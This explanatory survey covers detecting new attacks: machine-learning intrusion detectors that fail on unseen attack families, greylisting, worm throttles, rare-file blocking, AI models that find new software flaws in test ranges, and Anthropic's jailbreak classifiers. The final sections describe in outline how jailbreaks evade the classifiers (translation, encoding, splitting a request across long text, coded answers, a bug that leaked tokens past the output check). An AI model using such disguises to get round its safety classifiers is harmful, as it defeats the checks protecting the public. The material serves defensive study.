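Zaro (2026) originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a stand-in for new ones. The study included entirely new kinds of attack only to check that the stand-in was realistic. The stand-in proved unrealistic, and the mismatch became the subject of the paper, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*.

Zaro used a corrected version of a popular collection of network traffic from 2017, with six families of attack. Of the four classifiers, two combined many decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) and two were neural networks. Zaro set each threshold so that about 1% of benign connections would exceed it.

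For the altered attacks, Zaro changed only the 42 features (out of 82) that attackers can influence through what they send and when. The changes at most roughly doubled a typical value. Zaro tried several methods of choosing the changes and kept the results of the most effective one for each classifier. For the new attacks, Zaro retrained every classifier six times, leaving out a different attack family each time, and tested it on the missing family. The table shows detection rates.

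| Attacks in the test | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Known, altered to evade detection | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| New family, average of all six | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| New family: floods from many computers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New family: other denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
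| New family: password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.3% |
| New family: port scanning | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |

The average also includes botnets and web attacks, which had too few examples to give reliable results on their own. All four classifiers detected floods from many computers without training on them, probably because the training data still contained other denial-of-service attacks with similar statistics. But when those other attacks were left out instead, the neural networks missed about 96% of them, even after training on floods.

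Whether a classifier recognised a new family also depended heavily on chance. Zaro repeated each experiment five times with different random samples and starting values. The random forest detected more than 80% of port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. The transformer detected 88% of botnet connections in one run and none in the rest. Testing a detector only once could therefore give a very misleading result.

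The gap was smaller in a second traffic dataset, from 2018, where the random forest detected 83% of new families on average and XGBoost detected 71%. The convolutional network still detected only 29%.

Zaro's tree-based classifiers held up far better against disguises that resembled known attacks than did the decision tree tested by Homoliak and colleagues, which lost 59 points. Zaro suspects, but did not check, that the tree-based classifiers relied on features the attacker could not alter, such as the server's replies. Homoliak and colleagues disguised real connections, which could change the traffic in both directions, and trained on far fewer attacks. The size of the changes also matters, since the convolutional network's detection rate fell to 19% when Zaro allowed roughly fivefold changes.

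### High scores that still miss the attack

Many studies summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. When port scans were absent from its training data, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 but detected only 10% of the scans at a false positive rate of 1%.

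If every attack scores higher than 95% of benign traffic but lower than the remaining 5%, the AUROC is 0.95. A threshold that flags 6% of benign traffic catches every attack, but one that flags 1% catches none. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that produce too many alarms to be usable.

Zaro found the same problem with an autoencoder, which flags inputs it reconstructs poorly. The autoencoder was trained only on benign traffic, so every attack was new to it. Its AUROC averaged 0.90, but it detected 4.6% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. In a million connections that included 20 attacks, it would catch about one attack and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Detection was low because most attacks looked no more unusual than the odd connections in benign traffic.

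It is hard to hold the false positive rate at 1% when traffic changes. In another test, Zaro set the thresholds on earlier traffic and applied them to later traffic from the same recordings. The rate rose to between 1.4% and 1.6% for the three classifiers tested.

Attackers can also disguise their traffic to fool an autoencoder. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) studies an attack called PANDA, which alters the gaps between packets. The attacker trains a surrogate autoencoder on benign traffic and uses it to choose the changes. The paper adds a check for reconstruction errors concentrated in the timing data. This check caught 99.7% of the altered samples, with two false alarms among 39,058 unaltered ones.

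Those altered samples existed only as numbers in memory. To save them as network traffic, the researchers had to round the times to whole microseconds and keep the packets in order. This undid most of the disguise and returned the anomaly scores almost to their original values. A second check caught 98.6% of the saved samples, though the original autoencoder might have flagged many of them anyway. The tests also assumed that the attacker didn't know about either check.

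Contrastive training, which generally teaches a model to place similar inputs close together and different ones far apart, may do better with new attacks. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) confirms that ordinary classifiers do much worse on attack classes missing from their training data, but reports that contrastive training detected these classes significantly better than ordinary classifiers or anomaly detectors. Besides AUROC, the paper measures the false positive rate at which a detector catches 95% of each class, which is closer to what a security team needs to know.

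The definition of a new attack can also make a result look better than it is. *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026) reports 99.07% accuracy on novel attacks and a 2.21% false positive rate. But the paper counted inputs as zero-day attacks if they were far enough from known examples. A system can do well on such a test by measuring distance, even if it cannot recognise a new attack that resembles ordinary traffic.

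### Letting a classifier answer "unknown"

An ordinary classifier assigns every input one of the labels it learned, even if the input resembles none of its training examples. It may also assign that label with high confidence, because many classifiers' confidence rises with distance from the boundary between two classes, and an unfamiliar input can be far from that boundary. Open-set recognition allows the answer "unknown" when the training data give too little support for any learned label.

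*Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (Cruz, Coleman and colleagues, 2017) compared an ordinary SVM with a W-SVM, which was designed so that its confidence in a label falls to zero far from that label's training examples. Both classifiers identified individual types of attack, and the researchers applied minimum confidence thresholds to both. Some attack types appeared only in the test data, and the correct answer for these was "unknown".

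Both then answered 91.5% of the test correctly. Over 95% of the test data belonged to known types, so the overall accuracy said little about new ones. Cruz and colleagues therefore calculated a weighted accuracy,

A = (1 − w) · A_known + w · A_unknown,

where w is the importance of answering correctly on unknown types. The ordinary SVM was slightly better when w was zero, but the W-SVM was ahead by the time w reached 7%. To see why so little weight can be enough, suppose an open-set classifier loses one percentage point on known types and gains 20 on unknown ones. It breaks even when (1 − w) · 1 = w · 20, which gives a w of about 4.8%. The weight can exceed the share of unknown attacks in the traffic if missing one would be especially harmful.

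The data came from a 1999 collection that Cruz and colleagues considered useless for judging how well a detector would work on a modern network, and they presented the experiment as a test of the theory. They also noted that a new kind of harmless activity might rightly be labelled "unknown" too, which would give reviewers more work.

Zaro tested a simpler version of open-set recognition at a false positive rate of 1%. The tree-based classifiers learned a separate label for each attack family, and Zaro also flagged inputs that they classified as benign with low confidence. The average detection rate for new families fell from 76% to 67% for the random forest and rose from 40% to 53% for XGBoost. Nearly all of XGBoost's improvement came from the botnet family, which had only 221 test connections and gave widely varying results between runs.

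The low-confidence rule detected exactly as many attacks as flagging the inputs least likely to be benign. More advanced methods might do better, but labelling uncertain inputs "unknown" does not by itself help a classifier distinguish new attacks from unusual legitimate traffic. The label may still be useful if the defender treats unknown inputs differently from malicious ones, for example by holding them for review.

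### Finding more of the same

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave the best-known explanation for these difficulties in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why security teams rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions when it had succeeded in so many other fields. Their main argument was that machine learning is better at finding more of what it has already seen than at finding something new. An online shop can recommend products like those a customer has bought, and a spam filter can learn from many examples of spam and legitimate email. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity, so it has to treat whatever doesn't fit as a possible attack.

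Treating anything unfamiliar as an attack would work if the training data covered nearly everything normal, but network traffic is too varied for that. Mistakes also matter more than in product recommendation, because a customer can ignore a bad recommendation but an analyst has to investigate an alarm. An unusual connection may also be harmless. Cruz and colleagues give the example of a reconfigured system, which can look anomalous without any attack.

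Zaro's results largely support this argument. The autoencoder, which detected attacks only as departures from normal traffic, did much worse than the random forest, which was trained on other attacks. But the random forest still detected about three-quarters of attacks from new families on average, so training on known attacks can help detect new ones, at least when they have enough in common.

Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022), in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, defend anomaly detection on the grounds that attacks keep changing and a detector can't have examples of all of them. They argue more persuasively that an intruder who enters a network unnoticed through an unknown flaw can still produce visible changes in traffic by copying large amounts of data out. The detector may then catch the intruder without recognising how they got in.

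This is a good reply because it narrows what the detector has to find. Sommer and Paxson themselves recommended choosing a specific kind of activity and understanding why the detector should be able to find it, rather than looking for anything unusual.

In 2017, for example, Google caught cryptocurrency miners on its cloud computers. It did not have to recognise each stolen credit card or hijacked account, because the miners all did the same thing once they had a machine. The detector could look for the sharp change in resource use that Bursztein described, so Google didn't need to know what every customer's program did.

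The miners could also do little to disguise their activity, because the computing that exposed them was what earned them money. A miner who used only a tenth of a machine's capacity to avoid suspicion would earn about a tenth as much, whereas an attacker who pads a malicious email with innocent words can keep the whole payload. The popularity of mining may also have helped detection, since thousands of people watched online tutorials about it and many machines would have shown the same change.

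The Google case shows that anomaly detection can catch a new kind of abuse on a large scale, but Bursztein did not publish a detection rate or a false positive rate. Honest customers can also start using far more computing power overnight, for instance to render a film, so Google presumably needed some way to tell them from miners.

### A learned firewall and two new flaws

An attack on a newly discovered software flaw may still resemble attacks in a classifier's training data. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) argues that many detectors said to find zero-day attacks actually find unusual behaviour rather than attacks on unknown flaws. That behaviour may come from an attack on an old flaw.

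When attackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, they quickly produced mutated versions of the new attack. Cloudflare had to update the hand-written rules in its web application firewall repeatedly, so it supplemented them with a learned model that estimates how likely each request is to be malicious.

In January 2024, Cloudflare (2024) reported how this model handled two newly disclosed flaws in products from the software company Ivanti. One let attackers bypass authentication, and the other let them inject commands for the server to run. Cloudflare later said the model had detected the zero-day in Ivanti Connect Secure before its public disclosure.

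This is plausible because command injection is an old kind of attack. The flaw was new, but a request that exploits it still has to contain commands, which a model trained on other injections may recognise. An authentication bypass could be harder to detect, since a request for a restricted page need not contain anything that looks like a command.

The account comes from Cloudflare, which sells the firewall, and gives no detection or false positive rates for these attacks. Cloudflare also credited emergency rules with countering the threat, so customers did not depend on the model alone. The case is evidence that a classifier can recognise a familiar technique aimed at a new flaw, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a new technique.

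### AI models that look for new attacks

In 2018, Bursztein wrote that new attacks "don't happen very often", though they can do great damage. Finding one usually took skill and time, and attackers had little reason to try while variants of old attacks still worked. AI models have since greatly reduced the skill and time needed.

On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network, called Zero Energy, as having strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to obtain an administrator's credentials for the part of the network used for research. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12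 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The models did original research, forming hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

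Models have also found new flaws in real software. SecurityWeek reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had discovered two zero-day vulnerabilities on its own during a test on recently disclosed flaws. The security firm Irregular tests models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on 14% to 17% in each of the first three categories.

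These results make Bursztein's remark a poor basis for planning, because skill and cost no longer limit the supply of new attacks as they did in 2018. But the results show what models can do in tests, not how often criminals use new attacks. Bursztein was also writing about kinds of abuse that differ from what a classifier was trained on. A model could find a hundred unknown flaws that all lead to command injections similar to known ones, and Cloudflare's classifier might recognise most of them. None of the tests measured how many of the models' attacks would be new in this sense.

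AISI's test conditions also favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though no login credentials. Some Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the network was much simpler than most companies'.

The models succeeded despite the network's automated endpoint protection, but no security team was responding to alerts. A noisy attack could therefore succeed as easily as a quiet one unless the software blocked it. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, cautioned that the test did not prove that a model could evade a capable security team. But attempts are so cheap that an attacker caught by such a team can afford to try again with a different technique, and the team may have no examples of that one either.

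## Delaying or rationing unknown senders, files and connections

A defender who can't tell whether an unfamiliar input is an attack can delay it instead of accepting or rejecting it at once, or can let in only a few unfamiliar inputs an hour. The defender only has to recognize that an input is unfamiliar. A mail server, for example, can check whether it has received anything from the sender before.

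Delaying unknown senders, files and connections slows an attacker who needs the result of each probe to plan the next, because the attacker can run fewer probes a day. It also limits the harm an attack can do before defenders recognise it, which matters more when the attack is new and works the first time.

### Counting the attacks that get in

Suppose a service takes 6 hours to recognise a new attack and admits 10 unfamiliar inputs an hour. At most 60 attacks get in during that time, however many the attacker sends. Without the limit, an attacker who sent 1,000 an hour would get 6,000 in.

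Honest users face the same limit. If the service receives a million inputs a day and 2% of them are unfamiliar but benign, there are 20,000 such inputs for 240 places. Even on a day without attacks, 19,760 of them, almost 99%, would join the backlog.

To keep up with u unfamiliar benign inputs a day, the service has to admit at least u/24 an hour. If recognition takes H hours, the number of attacks that can get in is then at least

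H · u / 24,

which is the number of unfamiliar benign inputs that arrive in H hours. The table shows what happens when the service changes the allowance or gets better at sorting, with recognition still taking 6 hours.

| Unfamiliar but benign, per day | Places per hour | Benign inputs admitted per day, at most | Attacks admitted in 6 hours, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 240 | 60 |
| 20,000 | 833 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
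| 1,000 | 10 | 240 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 200 | 10 | 200 | 60 |

A larger allowance helps honest users but also lets in more attacks. Better sorting avoids this trade-off. If the service learns to recognise 99 out of 100 unfamiliar benign inputs as safe, only 200 a day are left, and they fit into the original 240 places. Recognising the attack faster also helps, without making things worse for honest users. With 833 places an hour, recognising it in one hour instead of six cuts the maximum number of attack inputs let in from 5,000 to 833.

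Bursztein advises having a way to delay or halt processing. This suggests a compromise in which the service normally keeps a large allowance and cuts it when something looks wrong. Honest users then wait only during an incident, but the first attacks arrive at the full rate.

These figures assume that all unfamiliar inputs share one allowance. If each unknown sender instead gets 10 places an hour, an attacker with 1,000 internet addresses gets 10,000. Herley and Schechter, in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Traffic at an Authentication Server*, note that many attackers have access to millions of addresses, and that honest users' traffic comes from many of the same addresses. A shared allowance limits the total number of places however many addresses an attacker has, but if nine in ten waiting inputs are attacks and the service picks at random, honest users get only one place in ten.

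The defender can instead hold every unfamiliar input for a fixed time and then admit it. All the honest inputs get through, but late. The hold doesn't reduce the number of attacks that get in unless somebody recognises them while they wait. Otherwise, an attacker who sends 1,000 an hour still gets 1,000 an hour in, starting later. A company that waits a week before installing a new version of a software package is relying on somebody else to find any problem in that time, so the delay achieves nothing if everyone waits and nobody examines the package.

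### Asking unknown mail servers to try again

Email has a built-in way to delay a message. A receiving server can answer with a temporary error, which means that the sending server should try again later. Greylisting uses this error for mail from unknown sources. Kucherawy and Crocker (2012), in *Email Greylisting*, a standards document for the internet, recommend these settings:

- The server records the sending computer's internet address, the sender's email address and the first recipient. If the combination is new, the server returns the temporary error.
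- It accepts another attempt between one minute and 24 hours later. After that, it treats the message as new.
- Once a retry succeeds, it accepts all mail from that internet address without delay.
- It forgets an address that has sent nothing recently, after a week at the earliest by default.

Greylisting works because much of the software written for sending spam doesn't retry failed deliveries. A spammer with millions of recipients gains more by moving on to the next one. Greylisting can therefore stop spam without examining its content. The delay may also help against spammers who do retry, since other people may have put the sender's address on a shared blacklist by then.

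Pagani, De Astis and colleagues tested greylisting on real malware in *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*. They ran 11 samples from four families on an isolated computer and redirected the outgoing spam to their own mail server. In 2014, these families sent 93% of the spam from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), or about 71% of all spam. Greylisting stopped every message from three of the families, which together sent 43% of all spam.

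The fourth family, Kelihos, got through. It waited at least 300 seconds before retrying, even when the server would have accepted a retry after five seconds. Popular greylisting software defaults to 300 seconds, so its developers probably chose the delay to match. Surprisingly, only one of the four families had adapted, although greylisting had been in use for more than ten years. A retry takes a spammer very little effort, but apparently enough servers accepted mail at once that the other families' developers didn't bother to add one.

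When Pagani and colleagues raised the hold to six hours, the Kelihos malware kept retrying and eventually delivered its messages. They concluded that a very short hold is best, because any hold stops software that never retries, and a long one mainly delays honest mail. This is right if greylisting works only by stopping software that doesn't retry, but a long hold could also give blacklists more time to identify the sender. Kelihos made many of its attempts within an hour and a half, and another group 22 to 25 hours after the first, so a six-hour hold would have given blacklists most of a day longer. The experiment didn't test whether they would have blocked the messages by then.

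A related trick, nolisting, did stop Kelihos. The defender lists a main mail server that doesn't answer and a backup that does. Kelihos tried only the main server. The other three families reached the backup, but none of the four got past both defences.

On a working mail server, it is harder to tell spam from legitimate mail that fails to retry. CircleID's *Greylisting Still Works* reports that about two-thirds of previously unseen internet addresses never retried successfully. That count doesn't show how much spam the server avoided, because one address may send far more messages than another.

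Greylisting delays legitimate mail by more than the set hold time, because the sending server decides when to retry. At a computer science department in Milan that used a five-minute hold, only half of the delayed messages arrived within ten minutes, and some took more than 50 minutes. These figures include any spam that got through. Such delays hardly matter for a newsletter, but a login code that is valid for ten minutes may expire before it arrives.

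Large providers can retry a message from several internet addresses, and a greylisting server can mistake each new address for a new sender. Gmail used seven addresses in turn for one test message. Two of the ten webmail providers that Pagani and colleagues tested gave up before the six-hour hold ended, AOL after only half an hour. AOL's first retry came after five and a half minutes, so a five-minute hold would have delayed its mail but not stopped it.

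Administrators deal with this by exempting the large providers. Kucherawy and Crocker expect most mail to come from exempt or known addresses after a training period, leaving only a small share to delay. This sorting produced the difference shown in the table. Servers that seldom send mail benefit least. If the receiving server deletes an address from its records after a week, a club that writes to its members once a month will have its mail delayed every time.

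Greylisting barely slows an attacker's experiments. After one successful retry, the server accepts everything from the same address, so a spammer sending 10,000 probes waits only for the first. The spam filter behind the greylisting still has to limit what it reveals to attackers.

Administrators must also decide how much the temporary error message should reveal. Kucherawy and Crocker report that some avoid mentioning greylisting, in case spammers learn from it when to try again. Others think that spamming software ignores the text, and that honest administrators need it to find out why their mail is late. Kelihos already used the default delay, so hiding the reason probably wouldn't have affected it.

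### Queueing connections to new computers

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without help from a person. In the early 2000s, worms could spread much faster than antivirus companies could write signatures. Williamson's 2002 HP Labs paper, *Throttling Viruses*, proposed slowing them down at the infected computer. The idea relies on infected computers trying to reach as many others as possible, while healthy ones make fewer connections, often to the same few machines.

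Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a program that works as follows:

1. It keeps a list of the last five addresses the computer contacted, and lets connections to these through at once.
2. It puts connections to any other address in a queue, unless the list has a free space.
3. Once a second, it releases the oldest connection in the queue, along with any others to the same address, and adds that address to the list in place of the oldest one.
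4. If the queue reaches 100, it blocks all further connections.

The length of the queue also serves as a detector. If a worm tries to contact r new computers a second and the throttle releases one, the queue grows by r − 1 a second and reaches 100 after

t = 100 / (r − 1) seconds.

With r = 2 this comes to 100 seconds, and with r = 10 to about 11 seconds. The measurements below combine those of Twycross and Williamson with a fuller set that the HP team published in Virus Bulletin (2003). The measurements for the slow worms match the formula well, while Nimda, a real worm from 2001, filled the queue faster than predicted.

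| Worm | New connections per second | Time until the throttle blocked it | Connections that got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 2 | 106 seconds | 104 |
| Test worm | 10 | 11.2 seconds | 11 |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.4 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.9 seconds | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| SQL Slammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

The throttle barely affected normal use. Three people used it for two months and made about 82,000 connections. Of these, 97.8% went through without delay, and the longest delay, which occurred once, was five seconds. Each person had about ten delayed connections a day and noticed none of them. Three users in a research laboratory are a small sample, but the throttle also raised no false worm alarms on larger recordings of HP's internal traffic.

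Delaying a connection is mild enough to be safe when the throttle is wrong, as Twycross and Williamson argue, but the final step of cutting the computer off from the network is not. The cut-off was safe in the trial because the queue never grew beyond five. On a computer running a web crawler or a security scanner, which is designed to contact many new machines, the queue would soon reach 100. The HP team accepted that such computers would be hard to throttle.

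The right limits also depend on the kind of traffic. For email, the team suggested a list of about 20 recent addresses and a limit of one new address every ten minutes. This would greatly slow an email worm, but someone inviting 30 new people to a party could wait about five hours for the last invitation to go out.

A throttle protects other computers rather than the one it runs on, so its value depends on how many people install it. In a test network of 16 computers, Nimda infected all of them in about 20 minutes when none had the throttle. Installing it on half of them didn't slow the infection. With 12 throttled, Nimda reached only about half of the computers in the same time, and with all 16 throttled, it didn't spread. (The Virus Bulletin article reports that Nimda took an hour to infect every computer with 12 throttled, but Twycross and Williamson found that it hadn't finished after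 70 minutes.) The worm's traffic fell more steadily, by about a quarter with four computers throttled and by around 90% with 12. Less traffic is useful in itself, because worms of this period disrupted networks by overloading them.

A worm can avoid the queue by making slightly less than one new connection a second. The HP team replied that slower defences can deal with slow worms. Their reply is reasonable for a worm that searches at random. Trying a million addresses takes 42 minutes at 400 connections a second but more than 11 days at one a second, which is long enough to write and distribute a signature. But a worm that already has the addresses of 100 vulnerable computers can reach all of them in under two minutes at the same slow rate.

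A worm can also disable the throttle, as Bugbear did with firewalls and antivirus software. The HP team therefore considered moving the throttle into the network, out of the worm's reach.

Wong et al. (2005) later compared several ways of limiting connections, using normal and attack traffic from a sizeable network. Limits based on DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses, made substantially fewer errors than those based on other traffic statistics. People and ordinary programs usually look up a name before connecting, while a worm that picks numeric addresses at random has no name to look up. A defender can therefore delay only connections made without a lookup, which disrupts less legitimate traffic and allows stricter limits on those connections.

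### Holding files that are new or rare

Microsoft Defender can stop a suspicious file from running for ten seconds while it waits for a verdict from Microsoft's servers. An administrator can extend this hold by up to 50 seconds. If no verdict arrives in time, Defender lets the file run. According to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*, the feature that uses this hold detects and blocks new malware within seconds.

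Holding a file for a minute helps only because the servers analyse files automatically. If recognising an attack took six hours, as in the earlier example, the hold would achieve nothing. But the hold inconveniences users so little that the US Department of Defense's configuration guide requires the full 50 extra seconds, according to Tenable's *Microsoft Defender AV must enable extended cloud check*.

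Companies can also turn on a much stricter rule, which Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* describes as blocking program files unless they are common enough, old enough or on a trusted list that Microsoft updates. The rule can block a file that doesn't look suspicious, and the block doesn't end after a minute. Administrators can exempt particular files and folders.

Microsoft lists the rule as a defence against polymorphic threats (mutated malware), and it suits them well because each new variant is a file that nobody has seen before. Hortea and colleagues showed that a language model can write such variants cheaply, but each one would be just as unfamiliar under this rule. Testing them in private wouldn't help the attacker either, because editing a file can't make it older or more common. An attacker who reuses one file for a long time may eventually satisfy the rule,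 but this also gives antivirus companies longer to find the file and write a signature.

It is unclear how well this works in practice, because Microsoft's reference gives no figures for attacks stopped or legitimate programs blocked. It also omits the required age and number of users. Keeping these thresholds secret makes it harder for attackers to plan around them, but administrators can't predict which programs the rule will block.

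Many legitimate programs are also rare. The administrator's guide *Block Executable Files with Prevalence Age or Trusted List Criteria* warns that the rule may block applications a company has written for its own use, which Microsoft's servers will rarely have recorded elsewhere. An update to a popular program creates a similar problem, because the new version is a new file. If a small software company's customers use the rule, they can't run its program until enough other people have.

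Official advice has become more cautious about blocking. An earlier version of the Department of Defense's guide, reproduced in Tenable's *Microsoft Defender AV must block executable files from running*, required companies and agencies that follow it to block such files. Under the version of May 2026, in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must audit executable files from running* (2026), they need only log them in audit mode. A widely used benchmark from the Center for Internet Security also recommends audit mode. The reason given in Tenable's copy of the benchmark is that organisations may find blocking too strict, and the logs still help people looking for intruders. However, the rule no longer limits how many attacks get in when it is in audit mode.

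Defender has a setting between the two that warns users and lets them unblock the file for 24 hours. Someone who writes an unusual program can then run it without calling the administrator. But the setting also leaves the decision to users whom an attacker may have just persuaded to open the file.

### Patient attackers and borrowed trust

An attacker who knows the waiting period can prepare for it. If a defender trusts senders after a week, the attacker can register a new one every day and leave each unused for a week, and after the first week will have a new trusted sender every day. The wait hinders the attacker more if the sender has to keep up normal activity throughout, or if the defender continues to watch it afterwards, but greylisting requires neither. Kucherawy and Crocker point out that a spammer who sends just often enough to stay in the server's records is never delayed again,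 and suggest also checking the sender's reputation.

Attackers can often save time by taking over something the defender already trusts. Spam from an established email account gets through far more often than spam from a new one, according to Herley and Schechter, which gives attackers a reason to guess passwords. Locking an account after three wrong guesses doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can try one common password on each of many accounts. Herley and Schechter put the success rate of such guesses at about 0.1% at best. At a provider with 100 million accounts, one guess per account could yield up to 100,000 established accounts.

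Exemptions create the same weakness. A greylisting server has to exempt the large webmail providers to avoid losing legitimate mail, so a spammer with a stolen webmail account skips the delay. On Windows, an attacker can use a program that is already old and common. Microsoft has separate rules against several ways of doing this, including a rule against genuine, signed drivers (programs that control hardware) with known flaws. Each improvement in sorting adds to what the defender trusts, and attackers can look for the weakest part.

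Limits on unfamiliar inputs mostly affect new and occasional users. If 2% of a service's inputs are unfamiliar, a regular customer may never notice the limit, while every input from a first-time customer falls under it. The average delay across all users would be small and wouldn't show this difference. A business that depends on new customers may lose more from the limit than from the attacks.

Rationing also works badly when an attacker needs only one success. A spammer who gets 60 messages in instead of 5,000 loses nearly all the profit, but an intruder may need only one employee to open a malicious file. If each file that arrives has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Cutting the number to 10 still leaves a 40% chance.

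A hold can do better, reducing the number to zero if somebody recognises the attack in time. But if an intruder makes a new file for a single company, nobody else has a chance to recognise it, and the file may run when the hold expires. Blocking rare files would still stop it, provided the company has turned the rule on and the file isn't old enough to pass. The company's own software would then need exemptions, and an intruder who learned which folders were exempt could put the file there.

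## Classifiers that guard AI models against misuse

Users of a public AI model expect an answer within seconds, so the company offering it can't hold an unfamiliar request for six hours. It has to decide at once whether someone asking about a toxin is a student or a would-be poisoner. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging a request to get around this training. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also run separate classifiers alongside their models.

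These classifiers face both mutated and zero-day inputs. A mutated input might be a dangerous request that has been translated, written in code or split into harmless-looking pieces. A zero-day input uses a new kind of disguise or asks for a new kind of dangerous help. A spammer only has to get a message through, but an attacker here also needs a usable answer from the model, so the defender has the advantage of being able to check both the request and the answer.

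### Training from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Anthropic developed to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and somebody without training would need reliable, detailed answers about most of them, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less dangerous.

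The "constitution" is a set of rules in plain language that lists harmful and harmless topics. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes school chemistry and the uses of common medicines. Anthropic turns the lists into a classifier in three steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions about the topics on both lists, and answers to them.
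2. Language models and other programs translate the examples, reword them and apply known jailbreaking methods.
3. A pair of smaller or similar language models learns to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones, with a collection of ordinary requests added to limit false alarms.

One classifier checks what the user sends, and the other checks the model's answer. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 already contained harmful information when the classifier stopped them.

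Written rules let Anthropic respond to a new danger by adding a topic and generating examples, without waiting for attackers to supply them. The rules also limit what a classifier covers, and the company's chemical weapons classifier, for example, was not meant to stop somebody planning a bank robbery.

### Strict enough to resist people, or lenient enough to use

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten test questions about weapons of mass destruction. About 183 actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. No report contained answers to more than five questions in full detail.

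The testers knew more than most attackers would, because Anthropic had described the system to them and, for most of the programme, told them which answers in their first submission had reached the half-detail mark. One report seemed successful until Anthropic found a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. As with Proofpoint's bounce messages, the weakness was in the system around the classifier.

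However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The result is therefore hard to apply to a real product, since no company could sell a model that refused so many requests.

The usually quoted figures for Constitutional Classifiers come from a later version, which covered only chemical weapons. A model guarded by this version refused over 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The attempts included methods absent from the training data, but nobody spent weeks adapting an attack to this version. It raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

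The false positives mainly affected people with a reason to ask about chemistry. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, 26% of the questions in a graduate-level chemistry test, and 1.5% of those in an easier test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones did not understand the harder questions well enough.

A leaky classifier can still do a lot of good if the attacker needs many answers in a row. Sharma and colleagues imagine a process of 50 steps in which a full answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and a half-detailed one gives 50%. They assume, from their best tester's results, that the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. The chance of completing a step is then

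0.6 · 0.95 + 0.4 · 0.50 = 0.77.

Without the classifiers, the chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. With them it is 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%. Real steps are not independent, and a person can ask again after a failure, so the true reduction is probably much smaller. The calculation also doesn't apply to every danger, because an attacker who wants a working exploit for one software flaw may need only one good answer.

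### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing found two ways past the paired classifiers. An attacker could scatter a request through a longer text so that the input classifier saw only harmless pieces, or have the model answer in coded language that looked harmless to the output classifier, which saw only the answer. In response, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

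Two disguises of this kind also reduced the model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74%, one to 49% and the other to 32%. An attacker who uses such a disguise may therefore get past the classifier but receive a wrong answer, though the large difference between the two suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

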